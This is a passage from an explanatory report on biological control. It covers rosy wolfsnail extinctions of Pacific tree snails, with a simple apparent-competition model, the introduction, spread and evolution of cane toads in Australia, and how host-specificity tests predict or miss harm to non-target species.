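Biologists have recognized more than 750 endemic land snail species in Hawaii, of which about 290 remain. The wolfsnail caused only part of that loss. People had cleared forest and collected shells, while rats, ants, lizards and another introduced predatory snail, *Oxychilus alliarius*, also did harm. Some species were declining before 1955.

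The evidence against the wolfsnail is strongest for the tree snails *Achatinella* and *Partulina*. Long-term studies found that more of these snails died where the wolfsnail was present, and that even a slight rise in deaths can eliminate a local population. Gerlach's page on the wolfsnail attributes the complete extinction of 27 species in their family to the predator introductions of the 1950s, with another 27 species extinct in the wild. These numbers are less certain than those for the Society Islands because other causes also contributed.

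In Hawaii, the rosy wolfsnail has also spread well beyond the range of its target, the giant African snail, which lives almost entirely below 500 metres. Wolfsnails live in forests near the highest points of Oahu and Kauai, where many of the surviving native snails are. These wolfsnails are too far from the gardens and farms below to control the pest there.

By 1993 officials had released wolfsnails in 27 island groups and continental countries, and a 2009 estimate attributes 134 land snail extinctions worldwide to them. Gerlach and colleagues cite this figure but describe most field evidence on the effects of predators introduced against the giant snail as anecdotal or correlational. The Society Islands are one of the few places where researchers reliably measured the decline of land snails.

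Many Pacific snails died out for other reasons. In Polynesia, carnivorous ants that Europeans brought by accident destroyed almost all of a group of several hundred snail species between 1900 and 1960, according to Tillier and Clarke. In the Gambier Islands, which have no recorded wolfsnails, only two of 36 endemic species survive, and habitat loss was the main cause of the extinctions.

Even if the true number is well below 134, the wolfsnail caused far more extinctions than its target, the giant African snail. The African snail ate crops and garden plants, but none of these researchers blames it for any extinctions.

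### Why rare snails get no relief

Wolfsnails that can feed on a pest need not starve when native snails run out. The ecologist Robert Holt, who introduced the term "apparent competition" in 1977, showed how this effect follows from simple equations.

Suppose that *N*₁ is the number of pest snails per hectare and *P* is the number of predators. When the pest is scarce and has no predators, it grows at a yearly rate *r*₁. Its growth slows as it becomes crowded and stops at *K*₁, the most that the habitat can support. The attack rate *a*₁ measures how readily each predator kills pests. The pest population then changes at the rate

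d*N*₁/d*t* = *r*₁*N*₁(1 − *N*₁/*K*₁) − *a*₁*N*₁*P*.

Predators multiply when pests are plentiful and decline when pests are scarce. The two populations settle when the pest reaches a density, *N*₁\*, that provides just enough food for the predators to replace themselves. The pest's rate of change is then zero. Dividing the equation by *N*₁ and solving for *P* gives the number of predators that the pest supports:

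*P*\* = (*r*₁/*a*₁)(1 − *N*₁\*/*K*₁).

Now add a native snail that is too rare to make any difference to the predators' food supply. It grows at rate *r*₂, and the predators attack it at rate *a*₂, so

d*N*₂/d*t* = *N*₂(*r*₂ − *a*₂*P*\*).

The native snail can persist only if *r*₂/*a*₂ is greater than *P*\*. This condition does not depend on how many native snails are left.

The following numbers are invented to show the size of the effect. The pest grows at *r*₁ = 2 a year and the native snail at *r*₂ = 0.4, and both attack rates are 0.001. If the predators hold the pest at a quarter of *K*₁, then *P*\* is 2,000 × 0.75, or 1,500 per hectare. This density is realistic, since Gerlach found between 1,000 and 4,000 wolfsnails per hectare on parts of Raiatea in 1991. The native population's growth rate is then 0.4 − 1.5, or −1.1 a year, so it loses about two-thirds of its snails annually. A population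 of 5,000 per hectare falls below one per hectare in just under eight years.

The native snail can also decline when control of the pest is poor:

| Pest density, as a share of *K*₁ | Predators per hectare | Native snail's yearly growth rate | Time for 5,000 to fall below one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1,500 | −1.1 | 8 years |
| 50% | 1,000 | −0.6 | 14 years |
| 75% | 500 | −0.1 | 85 years |
| 80% | 400 | 0 | No change |
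| 90% | 200 | +0.2 | Population grows |

Even when the predator reduces the pest by only a quarter, the native snail declines by about 10% a year. When the two attack rates are equal, they cancel out, and the native snail persists only if *r*₂/*r*₁ exceeds the fraction by which the predator reduces the pest. Here *r*₂/*r*₁ is 0.2, so any reduction of more than a fifth eventually eliminates the native snail.

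The native snail is in much greater danger if the predators prefer it to the pest. If they attack it five times as readily, enough predation to reduce the pest by just 4%, too little for a farmer to notice, will put the native snail on the path to extinction. An agent can therefore exterminate a native species while having almost no effect on its target.

The table assumes that the rate at which the predator attacks the pest, *a*₁, is fixed. If the predator instead controls the pest better because it attacks more readily, *a*₁ rises and *r*₁/*a*₁ falls. Predators are then most numerous when they hold the pest at half of *K*₁. This supports Pearson and Callaway's suggestion that moderately successful agents become the most abundant.

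### Where the model departs from Moorea

The model assumes that the native snail is rare, but *Partula* were abundant on Moorea when the wolfsnail arrived. They must have been an important part of the wolfsnail's diet, and may have allowed its numbers to rise quickly as it entered each valley. Direct predation is enough to explain the first collapse, whether or not giant African snails were nearby.

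The collapse was also faster than in the example. Some places that yielded large samples in 1980 had no *Partula* in 1982. For 5,000 snails per hectare to fall below one in two years, wolfsnails would have to kill them at a rate of about 4.7 a year, three times the rate in the example. A strong preference for *Partula* could produce that rate, as could a temporary surge in wolfsnails. Without any preference, 4,000 wolfsnails per hectare would come close to it.

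Apparent competition is more useful for explaining why the wolfsnail did not die out before the last *Partula*. In 1987 Murray and colleagues still found wolfsnails in places that had been without *Partula* the longest. Giant African snails had become very scarce by then, and had also declined in valleys the wolfsnail had not reached. The researchers did not know what kept the remaining wolfsnails alive.

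Smaller introduced snails could plausibly have fed the wolfsnail, filling the role that the model gives to the pest. People had brought about thirty land snail species to the French Pacific islands with their crops, and the wolfsnail's invasion of the Society Islands also reduced the numbers of a more recent arrival, *Ovachlamys fulgens*. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the wolfsnail's diet these snails provided.

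The model also has predator numbers stabilizing, but real wolfsnail numbers did not. Wolfsnails were dense in some of Raiatea's valleys in 1991 but rare in all of them by 2004. In 2017 Gerlach found only old shells in the lowlands of Raiatea and on Tahaa, Huahine, Bora Bora and Maupiti. Murray and colleagues had hoped for a crash like this, but it came too late to save most *Partula*.

Attack rates are unlikely to stay constant either. A full wolfsnail stops hunting, and some prey live where few wolfsnails go. The condition for persistence is therefore more useful for identifying the most vulnerable snails than for predicting when they will disappear.

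### The snails that survived on Tahiti

According to the model, a snail species should survive if it breeds quickly or is hard to catch, even if it was uncommon to begin with. Tahiti is a good place to test this because the American zoologist Henry Crampton collected 24,085 *Partula* from 62 of its valleys between 1906 and 1909.

About 79% of Crampton's snails were *P. otaheitana*, while only 3% were *P. clara* and 2% were *P. hyalina*. Surveys between 2004 and 2010 found surviving *Partula* in 38 low-lying valleys, 37 of which had only *P. clara* and *P. hyalina*. *P. otaheitana* had disappeared from the valleys entirely, despite having been far more common.

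Crampton had also dissected adult snails and counted the eggs, embryos and young inside them. *P. clara* and *P. hyalina* carried markedly more than the other species. Gerlach and colleagues take the survivors' unusually fast breeding as further evidence that predation caused the extinctions. The fast breeding also fits the model, in which a snail with a higher *r*₂ can withstand more predators.

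However, the dissections don't prove that the survivors gave birth more often. A snail may contain more young at one time because each takes longer to develop, and biologists do not know how long these species carry their young. *P. clara* and *P. hyalina* are also very closely related, so they may share some other trait that protects them.

If they did breed faster, it is odd that they were so much rarer than *P. otaheitana* a century ago. They may have been worse at competing for food or space. If so, the wolfsnail's arrival would have given them the advantage, because fast breeding then mattered more than competing well.

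Sunlight may also have helped *P. hyalina*. It has a white shell, and Crampton often found it at forest edges and in clearings, in direct sun that other *Partula* avoided. If the wolfsnail tolerates sun less well, it would attack snails there less often, which would lower *a*₂. *P. hyalina* survives in 31 of the 38 valleys and *P. clara* in 20, which fits the idea that sunny places offer extra protection.

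### Coexistence in the Indian Ocean

The wolfsnail seems to have done much less damage in the Mascarene Islands, an Indian Ocean group that includes Mauritius, Rodrigues and Réunion. Officials introduced it there between about 1960 and 1966, and native snails have lived alongside it for decades. Gerlach and colleagues find no clear evidence that it has reduced native snail populations anywhere in the Indian Ocean.

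They attribute this to evolutionary history. The region's other snails evolved alongside native predatory snails and acquired defensive behaviours and high rates of reproduction. In the model, these traits mean a lower *a*₂ and a higher *r*₂.

But the Mascarene snails may also have faced fewer wolfsnails. In 1991 wolfsnail densities were low across most of Réunion, although one site had 2,500 per hectare. The highest density on Mauritius was 1,000 per hectare, equal to the lowest of the four densities Gerlach reported from Raiatea. Rats, toads, tenrecs (insect-eating mammals) and forest loss also harm Mascarene snails, so a moderate effect of the wolfsnail would be hard to detect.

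The Seychelles are even weaker evidence of resistance, because most native snails there never encountered the wolfsnail. It never spread beyond about 20 hectares around the capital, probably because the degraded land nearby had too few snails to feed it.

Past exposure to predatory snails may not always protect native snails from the wolfsnail. New Caledonia's main island has native predatory snails, and several wolfsnail populations there died out. But on Maré, a smaller island nearby, the wolfsnail reduced the once widespread *Placostylus* snails to a single site. Maré's snails may have had less exposure to such predators than those on the main island.

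### Refuges in the mountains

High ground protected some tree snails, however fast or slowly they bred. Wolfsnails need temperatures that stay above about 10 °C, which on most of these islands keeps permanent populations below 1,000 to 1,200 metres. Tahiti has a lot of land above that height, and several partulid species survive in its cloud forests. Moorea's highest peak is only 1,207 metres, so almost the whole island was open to the predator. Most or all of the native snails' habitat on Oahu and Lanai is also open to it.

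A survey of Raiatea in 2000 found no living partulids. Six years later, a botanical and insect-collecting expedition came across two species on the island's highest mountain, as Lee, Burch and Ó Foighil report in *Not completely lost*. One of them, *P. meyeri*, lives above the wolfsnail's permanent range.

Cold gives only partial protection, because even a brief invasion can ruin a population that takes years to recover. Several other species disappeared from the same mountain, although nobody has recorded a live wolfsnail there. Gerlach and colleagues think that wolfsnails probably invaded briefly and then died out. On Tahiti, empty shells of adults and hatchlings at similar elevations suggest that wolfsnails occasionally climb from the valleys but cannot persist.

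A warmer climate may let wolfsnails live permanently at higher elevations. Raiatea's highest peak is 1,017 metres, so its last wild *Partula* have almost no higher ground to move to.

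## Cane toads in Australia: poison, spread and evolution

The cane toad (*Rhinella marina*, or *Bufo marinus* in older papers) does most of its harm in Australia by poisoning animals that eat it, whereas mongooses and rosy wolfsnails harm native animals by preying on them. The toad's skin glands produce a poison that attacks the heart. The toads have also changed since their release in 1935. Those at the western edge of their range travel more than twenty times as far in a night as those in areas the toads colonized long ago, and their offspring inherit this mobility.

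The cane toad comes from Central and South America and can weigh more than a kilogram. Sugar growers and their scientists carried it around the Caribbean and then across the Pacific. The Conversation's *Everyone agreed cane toads would be a winner for Australia* reports that the toad has colonised some 138 territories with human help.

### The 1935 release

Queensland's cane growers had been losing crops since the 1880s to white grubs, beetle larvae that eat the roots of the cane. PestSmart's *How did the cane toad arrive in Australia* reports up to 13 beetle species, all native to Australia. The most serious was the greyback cane beetle. Under pressure from growers, the state set up the Bureau of Sugar Experiment Stations in 1900. Its entomologists tried insecticides, soil fumigation, parasitic fungi and native insects, but found nothing both effective and affordable.

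The beetles were native and had not escaped their natural enemies, so the usual argument for classical biological control did not apply. The greyback became a pest because people planted large areas of sugar cane, an imported grass that its larvae could eat.

The case for the toad came from abroad. In 1932 Raquel Dexter presented a paper on the toad's diet in Puerto Rican cane fields to an international congress of sugar technologists. Cyril Pemberton, an entomologist from Hawaii, was so impressed that he shipped 154 toads home. Arthur Bell of the Queensland bureau also attended and sent back a favourable report. Accounts of success followed from Hawaii and the Philippines. Australians also had in mind their own recent success with the cactus moth, which had destroyed their prickly pear.

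The bureau sent its entomologist Reginald Mungomery to Honolulu. According to the Queensland Historical Atlas' *Introducing the cane toad*, he and two colleagues caught 102 toads on suburban lawns on the night of 1 June 1935. One died on the voyage. The other 101 reached the bureau's station near Gordonvale, in far north Queensland, on 22 June and spawned on 1 July. On 19 August, Mungomery and his assistant released 2,400 toads around Gordonvale.

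There is no evidence that they first checked whether the toads would eat the local beetles, and nobody assessed the risk to other animals. Mungomery knew such projects could go wrong. A year earlier he had written that in biological control "the path to successful achievement is strewn with the remains of optimistic attempts" (quoted in Shine and Phillips, 2014, *Unwelcome and unpredictable*).

Walter Froggatt, a retired chief entomologist of New South Wales, heard about the release from Pemberton and became its main public opponent. He warned that the toad "may become as great a pest as the rabbit or cactus" and persuaded the federal health department to ban further releases. Other scientists accused him of "an incurable bias". PestSmart dates the ban to December 1935, but a Sydney newspaper was already reporting the growers' protests against it on 29 November. The growers lobbied the Queensland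 government, which lobbied the prime minister, Joseph Lyons. He overruled the health department, and releases resumed in September 1936. By March 1937 the bureau had released about 62,000 young toads.

Keeping the ban would probably have slowed the invasion without preventing it. Thousands of young toads were already loose around Gordonvale and Innisfail when the ban began, and they could breed on their own.

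### Why the toads missed the beetles

The Rockhampton *Morning Bulletin* identified the flaw in the plan in 1935, as the toads arrived, in an article reprinted in *TOAD ARMY LANDS* (Miller, 2012). In Puerto Rico, the adult beetles fed in trees or other plants at night and returned to the soil each morning, so toads had regular chances to catch them on the ground. Adult greybacks, however, leave the soil and spend about 14 days in trees before coming down to lay eggs. They also feed on cane leaves, which are also out of a toad's reach.

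The larvae, which do most of the damage, are also hard for toads to catch because they feed on roots underground. Females lay their eggs 20 to 45 cm deep. Toads can therefore catch greybacks only as the beetles emerge from the soil or return to it. The *Morning Bulletin* expressed hope that this would give toads enough time to catch them.

By 1947 even Bell, by then the bureau's director, conceded that the toads had not been much use against cane beetles. Nobody had measured their effect on the beetles, so Shine, Ward-Fear and Brown (2020), in *A famous failure*, examined sugar production instead. They found no significant increase after the toads' release. The toads clearly did not rescue the industry, though a small benefit could have gone unnoticed because weather, planting and farming methods also affect production.

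Shine and colleagues suggest that the toads may even have helped the pests. Toads eat ants that prey on the beetles, and they poison monitor lizards, which also eat the beetles. They may also have increased the number of rodents, which eat cane and can eat toads without ill effect. These are plausible explanations for the failure rather than measured effects. Greyback larvae can still cost the industry up to A$40 million a year, according to *Belowground Ecology of Scarabs Feeding on Grass Roots* (Frew, Barnett and colleagues, 2016). Growers now control the larvae with chemical pesticides.

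### How the poison works

Two large parotoid glands behind a cane toad's eyes make and store bufadienolides, a group of poisons that act on the heart. When an animal seizes the toad, the glands release the poison into its mouth. Most Australian predators die within minutes of trying to eat a cane toad, according to *Taste aversion training can educate free-ranging crocodiles against toxic invaders*.

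The dose depends on the toad's size. *Changes in the chemical defenses of an invasive toad*, a 2026 paper on a related species, notes that toads with larger parotoid glands produce more poison. A predator big enough to swallow a large toad is therefore in particular danger, while one that eats a small toad may only get sick. The eggs and tadpoles are also poisonous and can kill animals that hunt in water.

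Australia has no native toads, and *Choosy cannibals* reports that none of its native animals makes bufadienolides. Its predators had therefore faced no pressure to evolve resistance or to avoid toads. Australian monitor lizards may have lost their ancestors' resistance. Genetic work published in 2013 traced their vulnerability to a mutation of four base pairs of DNA.

People noticed the poisoning early but did not always object to it. In 1947 Bell praised the toad for killing large numbers of snakes, usually dying in the process. The first survey of the toad's effects on native wildlife came out in 1975, forty years after the release.

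### Which predators declined

The main victims are large animals that eat frogs. *New Weapons in the Toad Toolkit* (Tingley, Capon and Shine, 2017) lists quolls (spotted marsupial carnivores), freshwater crocodiles, monitor lizards, skinks and snakes. In some places northern quolls disappeared when toads arrived, and their numbers have fallen by up to 97%.

Some of the best evidence that cane toads kill native predators comes from the yellow-spotted monitor, a lizard up to two metres long. Researchers who counted these monitors as the toads arrived recorded declines of more than 90%. In a separate experiment, researchers reduced the losses by teaching wild monitors to avoid toads, which suggests that toads, rather than drought or disease, were killing the lizards.

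Those counts covered only the first years after the toads arrived. To find out what happened later, Pettit, Crowther and colleagues (2021), in *Divergent long-term impacts of lethally toxic cane toads (Rhinella marina)*, compared 45 sites. Toads had not reached 11 of them and had reached the other 34 at different times, up to 80 years earlier. The researchers looked for yellow-spotted monitors at 24 tropical sites and for lace monitors, which are similar in size and diet, at 21 sites on the east coast. The same observer searched each site three times a day for five days, and eight baited cameras recorded animals that the searches missed. The team measured time since invasion in lizard generations because a species that matures sooner has more chances to recover.

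Yellow-spotted monitors were far scarcer where toads were present, and they showed no sign of recovery at most invaded sites. The abundance of lace monitors did not change significantly when toads arrived, although they were less common at sites invaded neither very early nor very recently.

Pettit and colleagues suggest that food explains the difference. Small mammal populations had already collapsed across tropical Australia but not in the east, so lace monitors had more to eat besides toads. But the two lizards also differ in habitat and climate, so the study cannot show that food was responsible. It also compared different places at about the same time, rather than following each place for 80 years, and some sites may have had fewer lizards before the toads came.

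The toads' impact on freshwater crocodiles varies more. *Taking the bait* reports significant declines in some populations and little effect in others. In the dry season these crocodiles crowd into shrinking pools, and hunger may drive some onto land, where they meet more toads. The danger therefore depends partly on how much other food a river provides.

### Animals that benefited

When toads kill a predator, its prey may increase. Over five years at one site, monitor lizards died from eating toads, and the crimson finches they hunted became much more common. Monitors also raid saltwater crocodile nests, and in the Northern Territory researchers have linked monitor deaths to a rise in the number of undamaged crocodile eggs.

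These gains are also non-target effects, and they are not always welcome. Birdwatchers may like having more finches, but more rodents can do more damage to cane. Tingley and colleagues describe the change in the food web as a cascade. The toads caused it without needing to eat the animals that benefited or compete with them.

### Recovery, learning and extinction

Some predators have learned to eat toads safely. Water rats cut them open and eat the heart and liver, leaving the poisonous skin. They developed this method within two years after toads reached their territory. Torresian crows flip toads over and eat them from the belly, and some freshwater crocodiles eat only the hind legs.

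Other species seem to have evolved. In less than 75 years, red-bellied black snakes in areas with toads became more resistant to the poison and less inclined to eat toads. This can happen because the individuals most willing to attack toads die first. *Shifts in the foraging tactics of crocodiles following invasion by toxic prey* notes that toads have altered the mix of sexes, body sizes and bold or shy individuals among surviving predators. A population may become safer from toads but remain much smaller than before they arrived.

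Yellow-spotted monitors are common at some sites near the original releases, where toads have lived longest. Across most of the invaded range, however, they persist but remain rare, according to *Choose your meals carefully if you need to coexist with a toxic invader*.

None of these studies attributes the complete extinction of a native species to the toads. The cane toad has therefore caused the loss of far fewer species than the rosy wolfsnail, which eliminated about thirty from a few small islands, although the toad has done harm over a far larger area. It has killed predators across a large part of a continent, but many of those species also live in places without toads or have populations that survived the invasion.

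### An accelerating invasion

*Constructing an Invasion Machine* (Hudson, McCurry and colleagues, 2016) reports that the toads spread 1 to 15 km a year in the first decades, and that the western front later advanced 55 to 60 km a year. The National Museum of Australia's *Introduction of cane toads*, updated in August 2025, gives 40 to 60 km a year.

Arrival dates provide a rough check. Toads averaged about 17 km a year over the roughly 830 km from Gordonvale to the Northern Territory border, which they reached in 1984. They covered the next 990 km, to Kununurra in Western Australia, by 2010, at about 38 km a year. These are straight-line averages, and people carried some toads by accident, but the pace still more than doubled. At 15 km a year all the way from Gordonvale, the toads would not have reached Kununurra until about 2056.

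Radio-tracking shows that toads in areas they colonized long ago typically end the night less than 10 m from where they began, while those at the invasion front move more than 200 m. A toad that went 200 m in the same direction every night would travel 73 km in a year, so a toad keeping up with a front that advances 55 to 60 km a year can rarely rest or detour.

The invasion did not accelerate everywhere. *Anthropogenically modified habitats favor bigger and bolder lizards* contrasts the toads' rapid spread west through the tropics with their slow spread south along the coast, where people helped by carrying them. Climate and landscape therefore also affect how fast the toads spread.

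### Spatial sorting

Part of the acceleration seems to come from spatial sorting, in which traits that help animals travel accumulate at the edge of an expanding range. As an invented example, suppose that toads in one district travel 5, 10 or 15 km in a year, and that their offspring travel the average of their parents' distances, give or take 5 km.

After one year, the only toads 15 km from the start are the fastest ones. They can breed only with one another, so their offspring travel 10, 15 or 20 km. The next year, the fastest offspring reach 35 km from the start and also breed with one another. Some of their young travel 25 km, which takes the front to 60 km. The front therefore advances 15 km in the first year, 20 km in the second and 25 km in the third.

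In a settled population, a fast toad usually breeds with a slower one, and their offspring are closer to the average. At the invasion front, slow toads are too far behind to breed with the fast ones. Real toads inherit speed less predictably than those in the example, so the change takes longer.

Spatial sorting requires only that fast toads arrive together, whereas natural selection requires them to survive better or leave more young. Natural selection may add to the effect, since the first toads to reach a place find plenty of food and few competitors. Hudson and colleagues consider both explanations possible, and the two are hard to tell apart by measuring wild toads.

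In *Rapid evolution of dispersal ability makes biological invasions faster and more variable*, Ochocki and Miller (2017) tested sorting directly with bean beetles. They let some populations spread normally through identical laboratory landscapes and disrupted the sorting in others. After ten generations, the populations with undisrupted sorting had spread 8.9% farther. This gain is much smaller than the toads' fourfold or greater increase in speed, so sorting may be only one of several causes of the toads' acceleration. The distance covered also varied 41 times as much between the populations with undisrupted sorting, so sorting can make an invasion harder to predict as well as faster.

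### Evidence from breeding experiments

Toads in the west might travel farther only because they grow up in hotter, drier country, which can affect how amphibians develop. To test this, researchers ran common-garden experiments, raising the offspring of toads from different regions under the same conditions. Hudson and colleagues report that the young inherited their parents' rate of travel and tendency to move in a straight line, so the difference is at least partly genetic.

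*Increased rates of dispersal of free-ranging cane toads (Rhinella marina)* compares toads in Australia, Hawaii and the native range. Toads in South America and Hawaii are relatively sedentary, like those in long-settled parts of Queensland. This means that toads at the front evolved to travel faster during the Australian invasion, rather than toads in Queensland becoming less mobile after settling down.

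The evidence on leg length is less consistent. Early studies found that toads at the invasion front had longer hind legs than those arriving a year later, and that longer-legged toads travelled faster. But when Hudson and colleagues scanned 55 toads from Queensland and Western Australia, the western toads' main lower-leg bone was 12.5% shorter and the upper bone of their front leg was 9.2% longer. The researchers suggest that the western toads travel in a rapid series of short hops, landing on stronger front legs, rather than in separate long leaps.

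*It is lonely at the front* may reconcile the results. It found that relative leg length fell as the toads crossed Australia, then rose again among those at the very front, so the answer depends on which populations researchers compare. Toads raised in captivity showed similar patterns. Yet the rise at the front may not fully explain the disagreement, because *The accelerating anuran* reports longer hind-leg bones at the front than in long-settled areas, the opposite of what the scans showed. That paper also found that the distance covered per hop explained only 10% of the variation in performance over a 15-metre course. The evidence that toads evolved to travel farther is therefore stronger than the evidence for any explanation based on their legs.

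Fast travel seems to have drawbacks. Toads at the invasion front often have spinal arthritis, and the distance toads travel each day declines rapidly in the years after they reach a place. Slower toads arriving later could explain part of that decline.

The toads have also evolved in ways unrelated to travel. Cane toad tadpoles in Australia track down newly hatched toads by their poison and eat them. *Choosy cannibals* suggests that the poison protected toads so well from other predators that they became crowded, and that the resulting competition favoured cannibalism.

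### The present range and recent findings

Cane toads occupy more than 1.2 million km², about 16% of Australia. They live across much of Queensland, in northern New South Wales, in the north of the Northern Territory and in the Kimberley region of Western Australia. Tingley and colleagues judged in 2017 that the toads had not yet spread to all the areas that suit them.

The western toads now live in places much hotter and drier than most of their native range. Like other cane toads, they have to rehydrate every few nights in water or on damp soil. Males seize females to mate, sometimes several males to one female, and the female may drown. A November 2025 study, *Arid habitats intensify sexual conflict in invasive cane toads (Rhinella marina)*, found that this conflict is worse in dry country, presumably because both sexes must gather at the few places with water.

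Australian cane toads seem to have adapted in a new way, despite their low genetic diversity, rather than by re-using old genetic differences between South America's rainforest toads and those from drier coastal areas. *Similar Habitat Gradients Across Native and Invasive Ranges Elicit Divergent Evolutionary Responses*, a genetic study from September 2026, compared DNA from 93 native and invasive toads. The genetic markers that stood out along the gradient from wet to dry country did not overlap between the two continents. However, 93 animals is a small sample for finding the genes involved.

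Toads also travel beyond the invasion front as stowaways. The Queenslander's *Cane toad's removal a 'huge relief' for southern state* (2026) reports that one such toad turned up near a wetland in the west of Adelaide in November 2026. South Australia is trying to stay free of them.

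## What host tests predict and what they miss

Before the 1935 release in Queensland, nobody checked whether cane toads would eat the local beetles or which native animals they might harm. Many countries now expect researchers to investigate both questions before releasing an agent. Their main tool is host-specificity testing, the quarantine trials that establish an agent's host range. These tests usually identify the species an agent can use, but they are much worse at predicting how much it will harm them.

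### How a test works

Researchers first list species that the agent might attack. They start with the target's closest relatives and then move to more distant ones, because an insect is more likely to accept species closely related to its usual host. They also add crops, rare native species and, for a weed agent, plants whose chemistry resembles the weed's.

Stahl, Babendreier and Haye (2018), in *Using the egg parasitoid Anastatus bifasciatus*, tested whether growers could safely release large numbers of a small European wasp against the brown marmorated stink bug, an Asian crop pest. The wasp lays its eggs inside the eggs of other insects. The researchers chose nine other true bugs, eight of them from the pest's own family, and 19 moths and butterflies. Some shared the pest's host plants, while others had eggs of a suitable size or were already rare.

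The next test is the no-choice test, in which researchers shut the agent in with a single species, so that it must accept that species or go without. Stahl and colleagues gave each female wasp ten eggs of one species for 24 hours, while other females received eggs of the pest, a stink bug, as a control. Only 46.5% of the control wasps produced offspring, and the figure varied from 13% to 86% between batches, so a wasp that failed to breed in a moth's eggs might have come from a poor batch.

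An agent may attack a species without being able to persist on it, so researchers also measure survival and breeding. Stahl and colleagues counted and sexed the offspring. For wasps raised on five of the non-target species, they recorded size, lifespan and how many young the females produced in 48 hours. Of the 28 species tested, 23 produced wasps. On 19 of the 28, females were not detectably less likely to breed than on the pest.

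A choice test then offers the agent the target and another species together. *Assessing the host range of Anastatus orientalis* reports tests of a related wasp against the spotted lanternfly, an Asian sap-feeding insect that has invaded the eastern United States. The wasp attacked 16 other species when it had no alternative. When it had a choice, it still attacked ten of them, though two only slightly. The researchers could not get enough eggs to retest three of the other six. Giant silk moths, native insects that an earlier agent already attacks, suffered most.

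According to *Aroplectrus dimerus (Hymenoptera: Eulophidae)*, a wasp proposed for use against the nettle caterpillar in Hawaii laid no eggs on any of the other caterpillars in choice tests, but parasitized 40–85% of the nettle caterpillars in the controls. Officials began releasing the wasp in 2010, and by 2011 pest numbers had fallen by 80–100% at the state's survey sites.

Finally, a regulator weighs the results, which in the United States is the Department of Agriculture's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS). For weed agents, a Technical Advisory Group of federal agencies and their Canadian and Mexican counterparts reviews each petition, according to iBiocontrol's *Classical weed biocontrol*, and some states also require their own approval. *Impacts of exotic biological control agents on non-target species and biodiversity* (Barratt and Ehlers, 2017) notes that many countries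 also ask applicants to estimate the benefits of a release and the losses from not going ahead. Undark's *Is It Time for a New Era in Invasive Species Control?* (2025) reports that testing and permitting take three to 15 years and cost $1 million to $2 million.

### Why the laboratory and the field disagree

An agent's physiological host range is all the species on which it can complete its life cycle, and its ecological host range is the species it attacks in the field. Weed researchers often call these the fundamental and realized host ranges, as *Successes we may not have had* does. No-choice tests measure the physiological range, which is usually wider than the ecological range because in the field an agent also has to find its host.

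In *Nontarget Effects* (2003), Louda, Pemberton and colleagues reviewed ten projects in which researchers had measured harm to other species. In one project, Hawaii had introduced a wasp to control fruit flies. The wasp parasitized 54% of the larvae of a different fly in small cages, but less than 1% in large field cages and in the wild. It searches for decaying fruit, so it rarely visits the plant stems that the other fly lives inside.

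Assessors can allow for this by multiplying probabilities. Suppose an agent kills 60% of the native caterpillars shut in with it. If it enters only a tenth of the caterpillars' habitat and is active for half of their season, it will kill about 3% of them (0.6 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.03). Kaufman and Wright checked this kind of calculation against three foreign wasps that attack a native Hawaiian moth. The predictions were reasonable when there were good records from the wasps' home ranges, but poor when records were scarce. The published records covered only farmland and grassland, so they didn't show whether the wasps would enter the moth's forests. Kaufman and Wright had to assume no overlap in their best case and complete overlap in their worst.

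Tests can also make an agent look safer than it is. *Larinus planus*, a European weevil that eats thistle seeds, reached the north-eastern United States by accident. In tests published in 1990, it laid eggs on two native thistles but no adults emerged, and the researcher concluded that it was unlikely to form significant populations on native species. State and federal agencies then spread it across the West to control Canada thistle, a European invader despite its name. In Colorado, the weevil destroyed 75% of the main seed-producing flower heads of Tracy's thistle, an uncommon native plant, while Canada thistles nearby showed no sign of the weevil. At that altitude, Tracy's thistle flowers earlier than Canada thistle, when the weevils are ready to lay eggs, and this timing apparently mattered more than any preference for Canada thistle.

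Even so, the tests can distinguish safer agents from more dangerous ones. New Zealand released two related wasps against weevils that damage pasture and forage crops, and researchers later compared them both in the laboratory and in the field. Louda and colleagues report the results:

| | *Microctonus aethiopoides* | *Microctonus hyperodae* |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 1982, after minimal testing | 1991, after extensive testing |
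| Weevil species attacked in the laboratory | 12 of 13 | 7 of 30 |
| Weevil species attacked in the field | 16 of 48 | 3 of 48 |
| Average parasitism of the non-target species attacked in the field | 23% | 2% |
| Field sites with attacks on non-target species | 17 of 33 | 2 of 33 |

The laboratory lists differed, so the percentages are not strictly comparable, but the tests ranked the two wasps correctly. In the tests, females of *M. aethiopoides* that first laid eggs in a native weevil later chose that weevil over the target, so an agent's preferences can depend on which host it meets first.

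### Why insect-eating agents are harder to test

Weed researchers have long tested host range because an insect that eats weeds might also eat crops. Researchers working on insect pests had no such incentive and took little interest in native insects until recently. Barratt and Ehlers judge that convincing safety data are still arguably harder to produce for agents that eat insects.

Relatedness is a less precise guide to what an agent will attack when the target is an insect than when it is a weed. In the weed projects that Louda and colleagues reviewed, the non-target plants that agents fed on were all in the target's genus or tribe, a group of closely related genera. In the insect projects, agents attacked a much wider range of species, in some cases across a whole order, such as the moths and butterflies. Testers therefore have to consider many more species, most of which biologists know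 little about. The moth genus *Udea* alone has 44 species found only in Hawaii.

Test animals are also harder to obtain than test plants. A botanist can grow a rare thistle from seed, but Stahl and colleagues had to collect bugs in Switzerland and Austria, catch moths at a light trap and buy others from breeders. They then had to keep them alive on the right plants until they laid eggs, which were usable for only a few days. Researchers can seldom do this for rare species, which are often the ones they most want to protect.

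### The thistle weevil: accepted risk, unexpected scale

The flowerhead weevil *Rhinocyllus conicus* was imported from Europe to control musk thistle and other introduced thistles. Its larvae eat developing seeds. Before the release, researchers knew that in Europe the weevil used seven of nine species of *Carduus*, the musk thistle's genus, and four of 17 species of *Cirsium*, the genus of North America's native thistles. In feeding tests, adults accepted 12 of 16 European thistles. The researchers offered the adults only one North American species, which they ate inconsistently. They did not test whether larvae could develop on any North American thistle.

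The researchers recognized that the weevil might use native thistles but expected no serious harm, because it preferred musk thistle, grew better on it, and would find native thistles only at low densities. Some ranchers considered attacks on native thistles a bonus.

By 2001 the weevil was using 22 of the more than 90 North American *Cirsium* species. In 1993 it reached sand prairie in Nebraska where no introduced thistles grew. There it attacked the native Platte thistle. Ecologists knew from earlier experiments that seed losses to native insects limited this plant's numbers. By 1996 the weevil had cut seed production by a further 86%, and the number of thistles on the study plots then fell sharply. A native fly that breeds in the same flower heads also declined.

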